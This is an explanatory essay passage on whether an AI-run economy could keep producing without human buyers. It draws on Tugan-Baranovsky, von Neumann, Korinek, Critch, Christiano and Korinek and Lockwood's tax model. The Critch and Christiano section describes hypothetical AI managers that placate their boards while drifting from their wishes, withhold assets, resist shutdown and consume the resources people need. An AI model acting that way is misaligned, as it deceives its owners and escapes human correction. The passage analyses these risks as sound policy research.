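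Flight also argues that automation would slow itself down. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than anyone uses now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once computing cost more than a person for some task, firms would keep the person. In the model's terms, *s* would fall to zero. This could delay layoffs for years, but only while demand for computing power exceeded supply.

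In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman looked at total spending. He argued that people who lose from AI will spend less, but if AI makes firms much more productive, prices will fall and everyone else will spend more because their income will go further. He could not think of a case in which technology caused a general economic crisis by wiping out an industry. Video rental shops, for example, vanished within a few years of 2005 without causing one.

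Krugman allows one exception, which is that if the losers were deeply in debt, they might have to cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but something close to it happens in the scenario, where well-paid borrowers with excellent credit can no longer afford their share of $13 trillion in mortgages. So the two sides disagree more about household debt than about AI. Falling prices would not help these borrowers, since a mortgage payment stays the same when groceries get cheaper.

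### Ending a slump without restoring people's influence

In a slump, total spending is too low to buy what the economy could produce, and governments and central banks have ways to raise it. Citrini Research argues that interest-rate cuts would fail in 2028 because an AI agent could still do a $180,000 job for $200 a month. That is a good reason to doubt that rate cuts would bring back the job, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would raise spending, since cheaper loans can still lead firms to build and people with secure incomes to buy.

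A government could also send people money. This risks inflation when there is too little to buy, but in the scenario there are too few buyers. Tax revenue is falling because the US government relies heavily on taxing wages, so officials consider paying for transfers with borrowing and a tax on AI computing. Politicians cannot agree, which delays the plan. A slump could therefore be long and painful, but it would not have to be permanent.

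People's share of spending could keep shrinking even after total spending recovered, or without any slump. Lichtenberg describes a parallel that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised during the debate, from Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. Output per person rose while wages stagnated, in a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who remarked on it at the time. Weak wages did not stop the growth, so demand must have come from something other than rising pay. But British factories still needed workers, who could eventually win higher wages, whereas the owners of an AI-run economy would not need workers.

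No such shift is visible in US consumer spending yet. It has made up roughly two-thirds of GDP for many years. But that figure combines everyone's purchases, so it would also stay level if owners' spending replaced the spending of the people they laid off.

The policy used to end a slump also affects who steers the economy afterwards. Transfers give households money for as long as the payments continue. A rate cut might work mainly by setting off a boom in data centres. Total spending would return to normal and firms would have enough customers again, but other firms would buy a larger share of output than before and households a smaller one.

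## Could machines keep producing for one another without human buyers?

A boom in data centres can make up for lost household spending because firms are customers too. In machine-to-machine production, automated firms sell to one another. If they needed no other buyers, they could keep producing even if people stopped spending. Economists were debating whether this is possible long before anyone could build such firms.

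### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who set out his theory in Russian in 1894 and later in German, thought production could keep growing even if people bought less. In his account, when a machine replaces a worker, the worker buys less food, but the factory buys more fuel, lubricating oil and machinery. Firms sell different things, but not necessarily fewer. In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, the Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin (1925) quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's extreme case, in which machines have replaced every worker but one, who keeps them all running. If the factory owners then consume less in order to invest more, the mines produce coal and iron only to expand the production of coal and iron, until the deposits run out.

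Tugan-Baranovsky's main evidence was a set of tables adapted from Karl Marx. They split an economy into industries that make machines and materials and industries that make consumer goods. With suitable numbers, all the output is sold even while consumption falls. Rosa Luxemburg replied in *The Accumulation of Capital* that such growth could continue for as long as there was ink and paper to write it down. The tables showed that the sales would add up, but gave no reason to think real businesses would make those sales.

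Luxemburg also quotes Karl Kautsky, a leading German Marxist, who thought Tugan-Baranovsky had mistaken a long supply chain for one that didn't need consumers. Peasants once grew flax and made it into linen with their own tools. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms might contribute to one shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that carried the cotton to port. In a country that specialised in rails and engines, heavy industry could seem independent of consumers when it was only several steps further from them. A boom in computer chips and turbines could give the same false impression today.

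Bukharin argued that there were only two possibilities. If the mines also supply textile mills and breweries, more coal eventually means more cloth and beer, and the economy will crash if nobody can buy them. If the mines supply only each other, in a closed loop, he thought their work had no more economic importance than ordering the last worker to spit at the ceiling all day. This is a good argument that a closed loop would be pointless for people, but not that it would stop. Bukharin also noted that a closed loop could never produce too much of everything, because too much iron would mean too little coal. Machine firms that traded only with each other would therefore escape the shortage of customers that Reuther warned about.

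The Polish economist Michał Kalecki (1967) raised a stronger objection in *The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovski and Rosa Luxemburg*. He accused Tugan-Baranovsky of confusing what may happen with what does happen. Any amount of output will sell if business owners invest enough, but nothing obliges them to. In Kalecki's example, they normally invest 7% of their capital each year, 3% to replace old equipment and 4% to expand. If they invest only 6% one year, orders for new equipment fall by about 14%. Equipment makers lay off workers, who then buy less, and owners respond to the unsold goods by investing even less.

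Owners need a reason to keep investing, and Kalecki thought new technology might provide one, because a firm with newer machines expects to outcompete a firm with older ones. He also agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that businesses exist to make a profit, so if coal and steel are profitable, producing them makes as much sense to their owners as producing bread. In *Economic Crisis and Crisis Theory*, Mattick (1974) reports that another Marxist economist, Rudolf Hilferding, agreed that production depends on profit and not on consumption.

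### A loop that grows

Bukharin also pointed out that many economists, including Tugan-Baranovsky, explained the value of coal and iron by the consumer goods they would eventually help to make. On that theory, coal that never helped to make boots or grow grain would seem to have no value, leaving no reason for anyone to pay for it.

In a simple hypothetical economy, robots can multiply without any consumer buying anything. Each robot mines 3 units of steel over one cycle and then wears out. Building a new robot takes 2 units of steel and almost no time. In the first cycle, 100 robots mine 300 units, which is enough to build 150 robots. Those 150 mine enough to build 225, and after ten cycles there are about 5,770.

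The steel can still have a price. If it sells for $10 a unit, a robot costs $20. A mining firm can borrow $20 to buy a robot and sell $30 worth of steel a cycle later, enough to repay the loan with $10 in interest. Firms will pay for steel because it makes robots, and for robots because they mine steel. The loop determines only how many units of steel a robot is worth, so it would work the same way if both prices doubled.

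The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, proved a similar result for any number of goods. He had first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. Each process *i* runs at a rate xᵢ, using aᵢⱼ of good *j* and making bᵢⱼ of it. If the whole economy grows by a factor α each period, it must make enough of every good to supply the next, larger round:

Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ

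Prices yⱼ and an interest factor β must also leave no process with a profit after it has paid interest on its inputs:

Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ

A good that the economy overproduces has a price of zero, and a process that would lose money is not used. These rules resemble the break-even rules in McAllester's economy, except that von Neumann's model has no shoppers whose willingness to pay sets the starting point for prices. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β. In the robot loop both are 1.5, so the number of robots grows by 50% a cycle and a loan costs 50% in interest.

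Von Neumann's proof assumes that every process uses or makes at least a trace of every good. Without this assumption, he notes, the economy might break up into disconnected parts. A separate machine economy would be one such part.

Von Neumann's economy has workers, but their food is an input, like the robot's steel. They consume only what they need to live, and all remaining output goes into expanding production. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model doesn't distinguish between producers and consumers.

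Any further human consumption would slow growth. If people took 60 of the first 300 units of steel to make bicycles, the remaining 240 would make 120 robots, and growth would fall from 50% to 20%. If they took 100 units, growth would stop.

The loop can grow only if each robot mines more steel than it takes to build another robot. If a robot took 2 units of steel to build but mined only 1.8, 100 robots could build only 90 replacements, and the loop would eventually die out. Von Neumann allowed for this: in his model, the growth factor α might be less than one. A real robot would also need chips, electricity and repairs. If people did any of that work, they would have wages to spend, so the loop would not be closed.

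He also assumed unlimited natural resources, but Tugan-Baranovsky's mines eventually ran out of coal. When land and energy are limited, machines that use more of them can leave less for people.

### People and machines on the same land

The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, studied this competition with a model that treats people and machines alike. In the model, people and machines both absorb resources, which maintain them, improve them or increase their numbers, and both supply work in return. Economists normally describe people as consuming and firms as investing in machines. A machine can absorb resources without being conscious or enjoying anything, as computer viruses already do.

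His simplest version has one kind of output, Y, and a fixed supply of land or energy, T:

Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work each human and each machine does. The exponent α, which is unrelated to von Neumann's growth factor, measures how much output depends on land.

Suppose there are 100 units of land and α is one half, so output is the square root of the product of land and work. A person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to live. A machine also needs 1 unit of output, for upkeep, but does 4 units of work. Without machines, the land supports 100 people. With machines, it can support at most about 133 people, alongside about 67 machines. It could also support 400 machines and no people.

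All three economies can continue indefinitely, with all their output used. Korinek describes the one without people as a well-functioning economy in which machines produce only for machines. He calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". The 400 machines provide plenty of demand if demand means that something uses the output.

Who controls the resources determines which of these economies comes about. In the economy with 133 people, total output is 200 units. The machines get 67, just enough for their upkeep, and the people get the other 133, of which only about 33 are wages and 100 are rent from the land. If machines improved until each did 10 units of work, a person's wage would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 units, but the same land could support about 278 people, who would live almost entirely on rent. They would prosper because they owned the land, and a person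 without any land would starve.

Korinek shows that as machines keep improving, wages and the number of people both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep, because AI systems have no property rights of their own.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources needed to make what people consume.
- Machines depend on some product that only human labour can help to make.

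In an AI-run economy, machines might not depend on anything people produce. A few essential human jobs could still protect people, but that protection would come from their work rather than their spending. People would probably also have to compete with machines for resources, since the land and energy used to grow food could supply data centres. Ownership is therefore the most plausible remaining protection.

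The example assumes that the number of people rises or falls until each has just enough to live on, which is harsher than modern life. Korinek took this assumption from Thomas Malthus, who wrote about population in 1798. Today's populations don't grow to match their income, so the figures are a better guide to who gets the resources than to how many people there will be.

In a recent lecture, Korinek again said that an economy doesn't need humans or their demand, but he didn't think people would want such an economy. He argued that living standards have risen since the Industrial Revolution because human labour was scarce while machines were easy to reproduce. No economic law guarantees that living standards will keep rising once AI can reproduce labour too.

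In the model, a machine-only economy can keep going, but the model doesn't cover how one would come about. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that machines might acquire resources legally, by starting with some and then being more productive or more patient than people. They might also outwit people or use force. He had earlier suggested that large technology companies are an early version of such machines, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while shareholders have little control. His evidence, such as high land prices in Silicon Valley and large corporate savings, is weak because it would also appear if those companies were simply good at selling to people.

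### Who would build the loop?

In *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time. Software runs the company and designs the batteries, robots make them, an automated fund owns the shares, and the company sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Each replacement might raise profits, but by the end nothing the company does is for a person.

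He also describes a loop much like the invented one above. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product, so they could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander doubts that anyone would build this loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. The next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person. Every chain of owners should also lead back to a person, because a person must have funded the first company, even if that company then invested in others. A rich person could pay for a closed loop, but Alexander asks why anyone would want to.

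One reason people might keep such a loop running is that it could be a very good investment. The hypothetical loop returns 50% a cycle, and an investor might not care that its only customers are robots. But investors usually want to take money out eventually, to buy a yacht or pay for retirement. Some of the steel then has to go towards things people want, and the loop is no longer closed. It would stay closed only if investors never took anything out, or tried to and couldn't.

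Alexander thinks that people could also lose control by accident. If 100 companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each slightly misunderstands what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something no person wants. He cites a real proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit tiny delays in financial news, and says he wasn't sure whose needs that would serve.

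If each company were 99% faithful to its customer's wishes, and the errors multiplied, only about 37% of the original wish would remain after 100 steps. But real errors don't have to multiply, because a steelmaker that gets the wrong ore can buy from another mine, which pushes the first mine back towards what its customers want. Competition should therefore correct much of the drift, as long as the mine depends on customers who themselves depend on people. A mine that found enough automated customers with the same odd requirements could drift much further.

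People might also create non-human buyers deliberately, such as an automated charity that pays for mathematical research forever. Alexander argued that these buyers would influence the economy only in proportion to their money, so an economy in which they accounted for 0.1% of the preferences would still mostly serve people. He did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before there was time to build one.

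### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how competition could lead machines to produce for one another without human buyers, even if no one intended it. In his scenario, software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading with each other faster than people can follow. Eventually these companies, which Critch calls a "production web", can make everything they need without outside input.

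At first, people do very well. The companies sell them a huge range of goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing any harm. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

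Critch tells the story in three versions. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks and regulators try harder to keep up. All three end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates and produces more. He concludes that fixing one company or AI system might not be enough, since another could take its place.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with Critch in a long online exchange. Critch had written that each company aimed, roughly, to maximise production. Christiano asked why a company would have that aim if its AI managers were working for its shareholders. He argued that people save and invest to get something they want later, and that production is only a means to that end. Competition might force every company to invest efficiently, but the proceeds would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend them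 on whatever they liked. If the AI managers refused to hand over the money, they would be misaligned, meaning they were not doing what their owners wanted, and Christiano thought this misalignment would be the real cause of the disaster.

Critch replied that owners who want to spend their wealth might lose out to those who plan only to acquire more. To see how quickly this could happen in the robot loop, suppose two owners start with 100 robots each. One reinvests all her profit, so her robots increase by 50% a cycle. The other spends 5% of his profit on himself, so his increase by 47.5%. After ten cycles, she has about 5,770 robots and he has about 4,870. His share of their combined robots has fallen only from 50% to 46%, and he can spend nearly 50 times as much on himself as he could at the start.

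Christiano made the same point with a rough estimate. If most owners saved 99% of their income and one saved 95%, the share held by the one who saved less would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Looking after people would cost so little in comparison that competition would take a very long time to make it unaffordable.

This reply is strong if owners differ only in how much they save. Critch also worried about how closely they supervise. In his account, an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer, even after the AI warns that its decisions will follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none wants to do so alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found the same problem with layoffs.

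Christiano didn't accept that an AI system in this position would be only slightly misaligned. If it kept the board happy while moving further from what the board really wanted, or kept the company's assets when the board asked for them back, it would be failing in the way alignment research aims to prevent. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is far from 1. As with Alexander's chain of companies, this matters only if the errors build up. An owner who could inspect and correct the results would have much less to fear from a system that was wrong one time in 10,000.

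For Critch to be right, companies must gain a lot from reducing supervision, their boards must fail to agree on a common limit, and the companies must keep using AI systems that have become hard to correct. Christiano has to assume that people can build AI systems that return control when asked, and that owners will ask before it is too late. He also has to assume that property rights will hold, because shares are worth little if only the AI systems that shareholders are trying to control can enforce them.

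Even if Christiano is right, his argument applies more to shareholders than to consumers. Someone without shares has no claim on the proceeds, however well the AI managers behave. The shareholders could also decide to keep reinvesting because they liked being rich. The factories would then produce mostly for other factories, as Tugan-Baranovsky described, and this would be what their human owners wanted.

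The researcher Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, argued that governments would step in before companies destroyed what people need to live. Powerful states already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons far less serious than the threat of extinction. Only a few states would need to agree, and they are rich enough to accept slower growth. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that they and everyone else were going to die.

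Shulman assumed that the advisers would be trustworthy and that the leading states would stay ahead of smaller countries and private firms. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing societies would give up control of their technology step by step until it wiped people out. That estimate is a judgement, since neither he nor Shulman had data from an economy like this.

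In the version of Critch's story with more active regulators, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments can't do it without fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. A boycott would also fail, because the companies no longer need to sell to people, who still depend on them for food. It could have worked earlier, when the companies still needed those sales, but the goods were cheap then and few customers would have seen a reason to stop buying.

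## What share of output would human spending command?

People can lose influence over production even if their incomes and tastes stay the same, because another buyer may be willing to pay more. In Critch's story, automated companies used up the farmland and water that people needed. In an ordinary market, a rich enough buyer could do much the same legally by buying the land and water.

### Outbid for electricity

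In the bread-and-games economy, 90 units of electricity a day made 30 loaves, which sold for $7 each, and 30 games, which sold for $14 each. Suppose a group of automated firms now offers $9 a unit for as much electricity as it can get, to run and build more machines that will never make anything for people.

The bakery can afford electricity only if a loaf sells for at least $9. People will pay $10 − 0.1*b* for a loaf, which is $9 when there are 10 loaves. A game uses two units of electricity, so it has to sell for at least $18, and people will buy only 10 at that price. The bakery and the games factory now use 30 units together, and the machines use the other 60. People have two-thirds fewer loaves and games than before, though nobody has become poorer or likes bread any less. Their spending falls from $630 to $270 a day, while the machines spend $540, so the human spending share drops from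 100% to a third.

Whoever owns the electricity benefits, because it now brings in $810 a day. If the shoppers own it, they could come out ahead, as long as there is something else they want to buy with the extra money. But if the machines raised their bid to $10, people would buy no bread or games.

Shoppers can still influence production, but how much depends on how the machines bid. Suppose people come to want more bread, as in the original example, and will pay $13 − 0.1*b* for a loaf. If the machines still refuse to pay more than $9, the bakery outbids them and makes 40 loaves, and the machines are left with 30 units instead of 60. But if the machines will pay whatever it takes to keep their 60 units, people have only 30 units to divide up, and they can have 20 more loaves only if the factory stops making games. When the machines bid this way, people steer only their own third of the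 economy.

### Data centres and houses

US data centres already compete with other buyers for workers and materials. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3%. These figures include ordinary office computers, so the increase is a better indication of AI's contribution than the total.

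AI accounts for a larger share of growth than of output. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, about a third of the economy's 2.1% annual growth rate, even though the US imports much of the equipment (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Growth reached 4.3% in the third quarter, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending.

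Home building has meanwhile declined, with residential investment falling at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter on the first estimate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres crowded it out. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. He also mentions deportations and higher interest rates, so AI is probably only part of the explanation. A family that puts off buying a new house because builders have become too expensive is in much the same position as the bread buyers.

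The resemblance is limited because the companies that build data centres, like Kautsky's rail and engine makers, still ultimately depend on consumers. The boom has also left consumers' share of GDP almost unchanged so far, as imports rose and other kinds of building shrank.

AI investment may take a larger share in the next few years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the US projects it counts would require an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification or highway booms took. That would still be much less than consumers spend, so the example, in which the machine buyer does two-thirds of all spending, describes a very different economy from today's.

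### Taxing an AI owner

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how much people could get from an economy run by AI. They think AI could undermine the tax system in two stages. In the first, AI takes over the work, so wages and the revenue from taxing them shrink. People still own the machines and buy what they make, so the government can tax those purchases instead. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of output for their own purposes or to expand. A tax on people's purchases can't reach that output, so the government has to tax the AI systems' capital.

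In Korinek and Lockwood's model of this later stage, one AI entity owns all the capital and makes all spending and investment decisions. The entity could be an AI system that accumulates resources for itself, but they say it could also represent an AI industry with a few human owners, who already consume almost everything they want and reinvest the rest. The human spending share could therefore collapse even while people still owned everything.

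The entity starts each year with capital K, which becomes AK by the end of the year. AK includes what remains of the original capital after wear and tear. If A is 1.25, 100 units of capital become 125, so net output is 25.

The entity first spends some of the 125 on its own goals. How much depends on its patience, γ. If γ is 0.96, it gives a benefit next year 96% of the weight of the same benefit now. Korinek and Lockwood assume that it gains as much from each doubling of its spending as from the last, and show that it will then always spend a fraction 1 − γ of what it has, whatever the tax rate. That leaves γAK. The government takes a fraction τ of this and gives it to people to consume, and the entity reinvests the rest:

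cₜ = τγAKₜ and Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ)γAKₜ

Here cₜ is what people consume in year t. A higher tax lets them consume more now but leaves less capital to tax later, so Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

### Deriving the best tax

People have their own patience, β, and they also gain equally from each doubling of consumption. The government therefore chooses the tax that maximises the sum of βᵗ ln cₜ over all future years. Starting with capital K₀, people's consumption in year t is

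cₜ = τγAK₀[(1 − τ)γA]ᵗ

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only two parts of it depend on the tax: ln τ, which appears every year, and t ln(1 − τ), which grows as the years go by. Added up over all years, they come to

ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

Raising the tax increases the left-hand term, because people get more of each year's harvest, and reduces the right-hand one, because the capital grows more slowly. At the best rate, a tiny increase in the tax adds exactly as much as it takes away:

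1/((1 − β)τ) = β/((1 − β)²(1 − τ))

This simplifies to (1 − β)(1 − τ) = βτ, so τ = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, the best tax is 4% a year. A and γ have dropped out, so the rate depends only on how patient people are, not on the AI entity's productivity or goals.

In the example, a 4% rate takes about 19% of the entity's net output, because the government charges it on nearly all the entity's capital as well as on the year's output. The entity spends 5 of its 125 units on its own goals, and 4% of the remaining 120 is 4.8, compared with a net output of 25.

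Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who gain less from becoming richer when they are already rich. They lower σ, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, from 1 to 0.5. The best tax then rises to about 11%, because people who expect to be much richer later would rather have more now. The tax rates in the table come from Korinek and Lockwood, and the shares of net output are calculated from their equations, with β and γ at 0.96 and γA at 1.2.

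| Case | Tax | People's consumption | AI entity's own goals | Reinvested | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 4% | 19% | 20% | 61% | 15% |
| σ = 0.5 | 11% | 51% | 20% | 29% | 7% |

People's share is very different in the two cases, even though the AI entity is equally productive and equally patient in both. A bigger share doesn't always mean more to consume. People start with over two and a half times as much under the 11% tax, but the economy grows more slowly under that tax, so after about 14 years they would have more under the 4% tax.

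### When a small share is what people want

Korinek and Lockwood briefly consider an AI entity run by a nonprofit, whose only goal is people's welfare. It would give people a fraction 1 − β of everything it had, which is 5 of the 125 units in the σ = 1 case, and reinvest the other 120. People would get 20% of net output, hardly more than the 19% they get from an AI entity that spends as much on itself.

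So a low human spending share doesn't prove that people have lost control, since patient people might choose it for the sake of growth. If people became less patient, the nonprofit would reinvest less, but the selfish entity would keep spending 5 units on itself whatever they wanted. All the nonprofit's new capital is for people's later use, like the coffee roaster's second machine, whereas the selfish entity's new capital partly serves its own goals.

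The model has only one kind of output, so it can't show whether people would get necessities or entertainment. It also assumes that the government can collect the tax and that the AI entity pays without hiding its capital or lobbying for a lower rate. Existing corporate taxes might be a starting point, but Korinek and Lockwood point out that these taxes let firms deduct depreciation and interest, and so come close to exempting the ordinary return on capital. A tax on the AI entity would have to cover that return.

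### Fixed and rising payments

Under Korinek and Lockwood's tax, people's income grows as fast as the economy. A government could instead promise everyone a fixed standard of living, for example with a basic income that rises only with prices. The two incomes would stay close for a long time in a slow-growing economy but would soon be very different in a fast-growing one.

Suppose output is 100 units and transfers are 30. If output grows by 20% a year, it reaches about 619 units after ten years. A fixed transfer of 30 would then equal about 5% of output, and less than 1% after twenty years. A transfer set at 30% of output would grow to about 186 units after ten years. If output grew by only 2% a year, the fixed transfer would still equal about 25% of output after ten years.

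If people live on these transfers, their share of spending has fallen from 30% to 5%, even though nobody's payment has been cut. A household that was comfortable at the start may see no reason to complain.

This matters most for things machines can't make more of. If every buyer spends the same fraction of its budget on land, people with 30% of total spending get 30% of the land, and people with 5% get 5%. The price of land rises as other buyers get richer, so a payment that keeps up with average prices may fall behind the price of a home. In the bread example, $70 bought ten loaves before the machines arrived and fewer than eight afterwards. If software got cheaper at the same time, average prices might not rise, and a payment tied to them would stay at $70.

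One way to link people's income to output is to let them own some of the capital. Korinek and Lockwood discuss government funds that would hold shares in AI companies, and schemes that would give such shares to everyone. The returns would stay modest if AI proved disappointing and would probably rise if it transformed the economy, so politicians wouldn't need to keep voting to increase the payments.

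### Comfortable but outbid

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep or even increase their wealth but lose their share of economic influence. GDP would grow quickly and technology would advance, which could hide this loss. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might go into computing for purposes unrelated to people.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich, either because AI systems outbid them for scarce resources or because the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains they depend on.

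The cost of designing a game shows how this could happen before people run out of money. In an earlier version of the example, designing the game took 20 units of electricity, which was worthwhile when people were the only buyers. With the machines paying $9 a unit, the design costs $180. People would still pay more for each of the first 10 copies than the electricity to make it costs, but the difference adds up to only $10, so nobody would design the game even if the seller could charge each person the most they were willing to pay. A hospital, a railway or a factory that makes a rare medicine also has costs that stay much the same however few people use it, so it could close while many people still wanted it.

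The main reply to the worry about relative disempowerment is that a small share of a vast economy could still provide a very good life. Consumption is now 68% of output, so if the economy grew 1,000-fold and people got only 1% of it, they could consume about 15 times as much as they do today. Christiano made a similar point about owners who save less than their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues would still count such a fall in humanity's share as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its chosen ends.

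The reply is strong for medicines, films and most manufactured goods, because machines could make far more of them, but weaker for land, clean water and other things in limited supply, which go to the highest bidder. It also fails when people want to change what the rest of the economy does. If they wanted to keep a valley free of data centres, their 1% of spending would have little effect against the other 99%, however well they lived.

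This loss would matter to each person, even though each person's share of spending is already tiny, because most other buyers today are people who want many of the same things. A person who needs a rare medicine benefits from everyone else who buys it, because together they pay for the factory. Machine buyers would not help pay for it unless they also had a use for the medicine.

### The richest tenth

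The human spending share doesn't measure how many people are steering the economy, and economists disagree widely about how concentrated US consumer spending already is. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) compares the main estimates of the share spent by the highest-income tenth of households. Moody's Analytics puts it at more than 45%, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey put it at 23% in 2024 and an experimental government measure at 25.7% in 2023.

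The average household in the top tenth spends over seven times as much as the average household in the other nine-tenths according to Moody's figures, but less than three times as much according to the survey's.

The estimates differ so much mainly because they treat saving and missing data differently. Moody's infers each income group's spending by subtracting its estimated savings from its income, so an error in estimating rich households' savings becomes an error in their spending. The survey asks people what they bought, but it captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts and probably includes too few billionaires. Horwich notes that the experimental measure corrects for some of the missing spending and is still close to the survey, which is some evidence against Moody's much higher figure. Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that he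 was more confident in the trend than in the level.

The trend is disputed too. According to Fortune (2026), Moody's found that spending by the top fifth rose 4% after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while spending by everyone else was flat. But the experimental measure gives the top tenth a slightly smaller share in 2023 than in 2000. Horwich also cites Dallas Fed researchers who used a version of Moody's method and found that the top fifth's share was already 53% by the 1990s, compared with 57% in recent years. The evidence therefore supports a large and fairly stable gap better than a recent surge.

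AI may still be changing where rich households' money comes from. Baker attributes much of the recent growth in consumption to gains in share prices, which he links to AI. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reports that the real wealth of the top 1% of earners has grown by more than 25% since 2023, mostly because of financial assets, compared with less than 10% for the middle 40% of households. This gap would matter much more if AI replaced paid work, because households with few assets would have little to spend except transfers. The bakery would then mostly bake what people who owned shares in AI companies wanted.

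## Does income from transfers give people any leverage?

Someone who lives on a transfer can switch bakeries just as a wage earner can. But they have little leverage over whoever pays the transfer, because refusing the payment only saves the payer money. Workers who want more money, by contrast, can threaten to strike, and taxpayers who want better roads can threaten to stop paying taxes.

In an AI-run economy, people's power as consumers would depend on someone else's decisions about how much money to give them, on what conditions, and what they may buy with it.

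### Money with strings attached

Suppose a government pays each person $100 a week in cash, and a typical person spends $40 of it on food. If the government replaces $30 of the cash with a food voucher, that person buys the same things as before. If it replaces $60, they have to buy $20 more food than they wanted, or sell or trade the voucher. Any extra orders that farmers and bakers get then reflect what the government wants rather than what shoppers want. If the government hands out the food itself, bakeries have to satisfy officials instead of shoppers.

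These restrictions can be worth having. A government that provides hospital care directly can keep a hospital open when too few patients could pay for it. But the government, rather than patients, then decides which hospitals are built.

Digital money allows much finer control. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 people 200 yuan each in a trial of the country's digital currency. The money worked only at designated shops in one district and expired within about a week. This was a small gift on top of people's ordinary income. A government that paid people's whole income this way could stop them buying from a particular shop or newspaper without banning it, and could change the rules overnight.

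Unrestricted cash gives people much more choice in how to use it. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The first group spent about $310 a month more than the second. The biggest increases were $67 for food, $52 for rent and $50 for transport, and they spent $22 more on helping other people. They saved some of the rest and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week.

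No official chose that mixture, so cash does seem to let people express their own priorities in the market. But most participants had other income, and there were too few of them to change what shops stocked. They also had no say in the size of the payment, which stopped after three years, as planned.

### Governments that don't need their people's money

Most governments today need their people to work. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. They recommend moving towards taxes on consumption as AI replaces workers.

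People would still pay sales tax when they shopped, but this would give them little leverage if the money came from the government. With a 20% sales tax, a $100 government payment buys only what $83 would buy without the tax. The government would be taking back some of its own money, and the rest of its revenue would have to come from AI companies or their owners.

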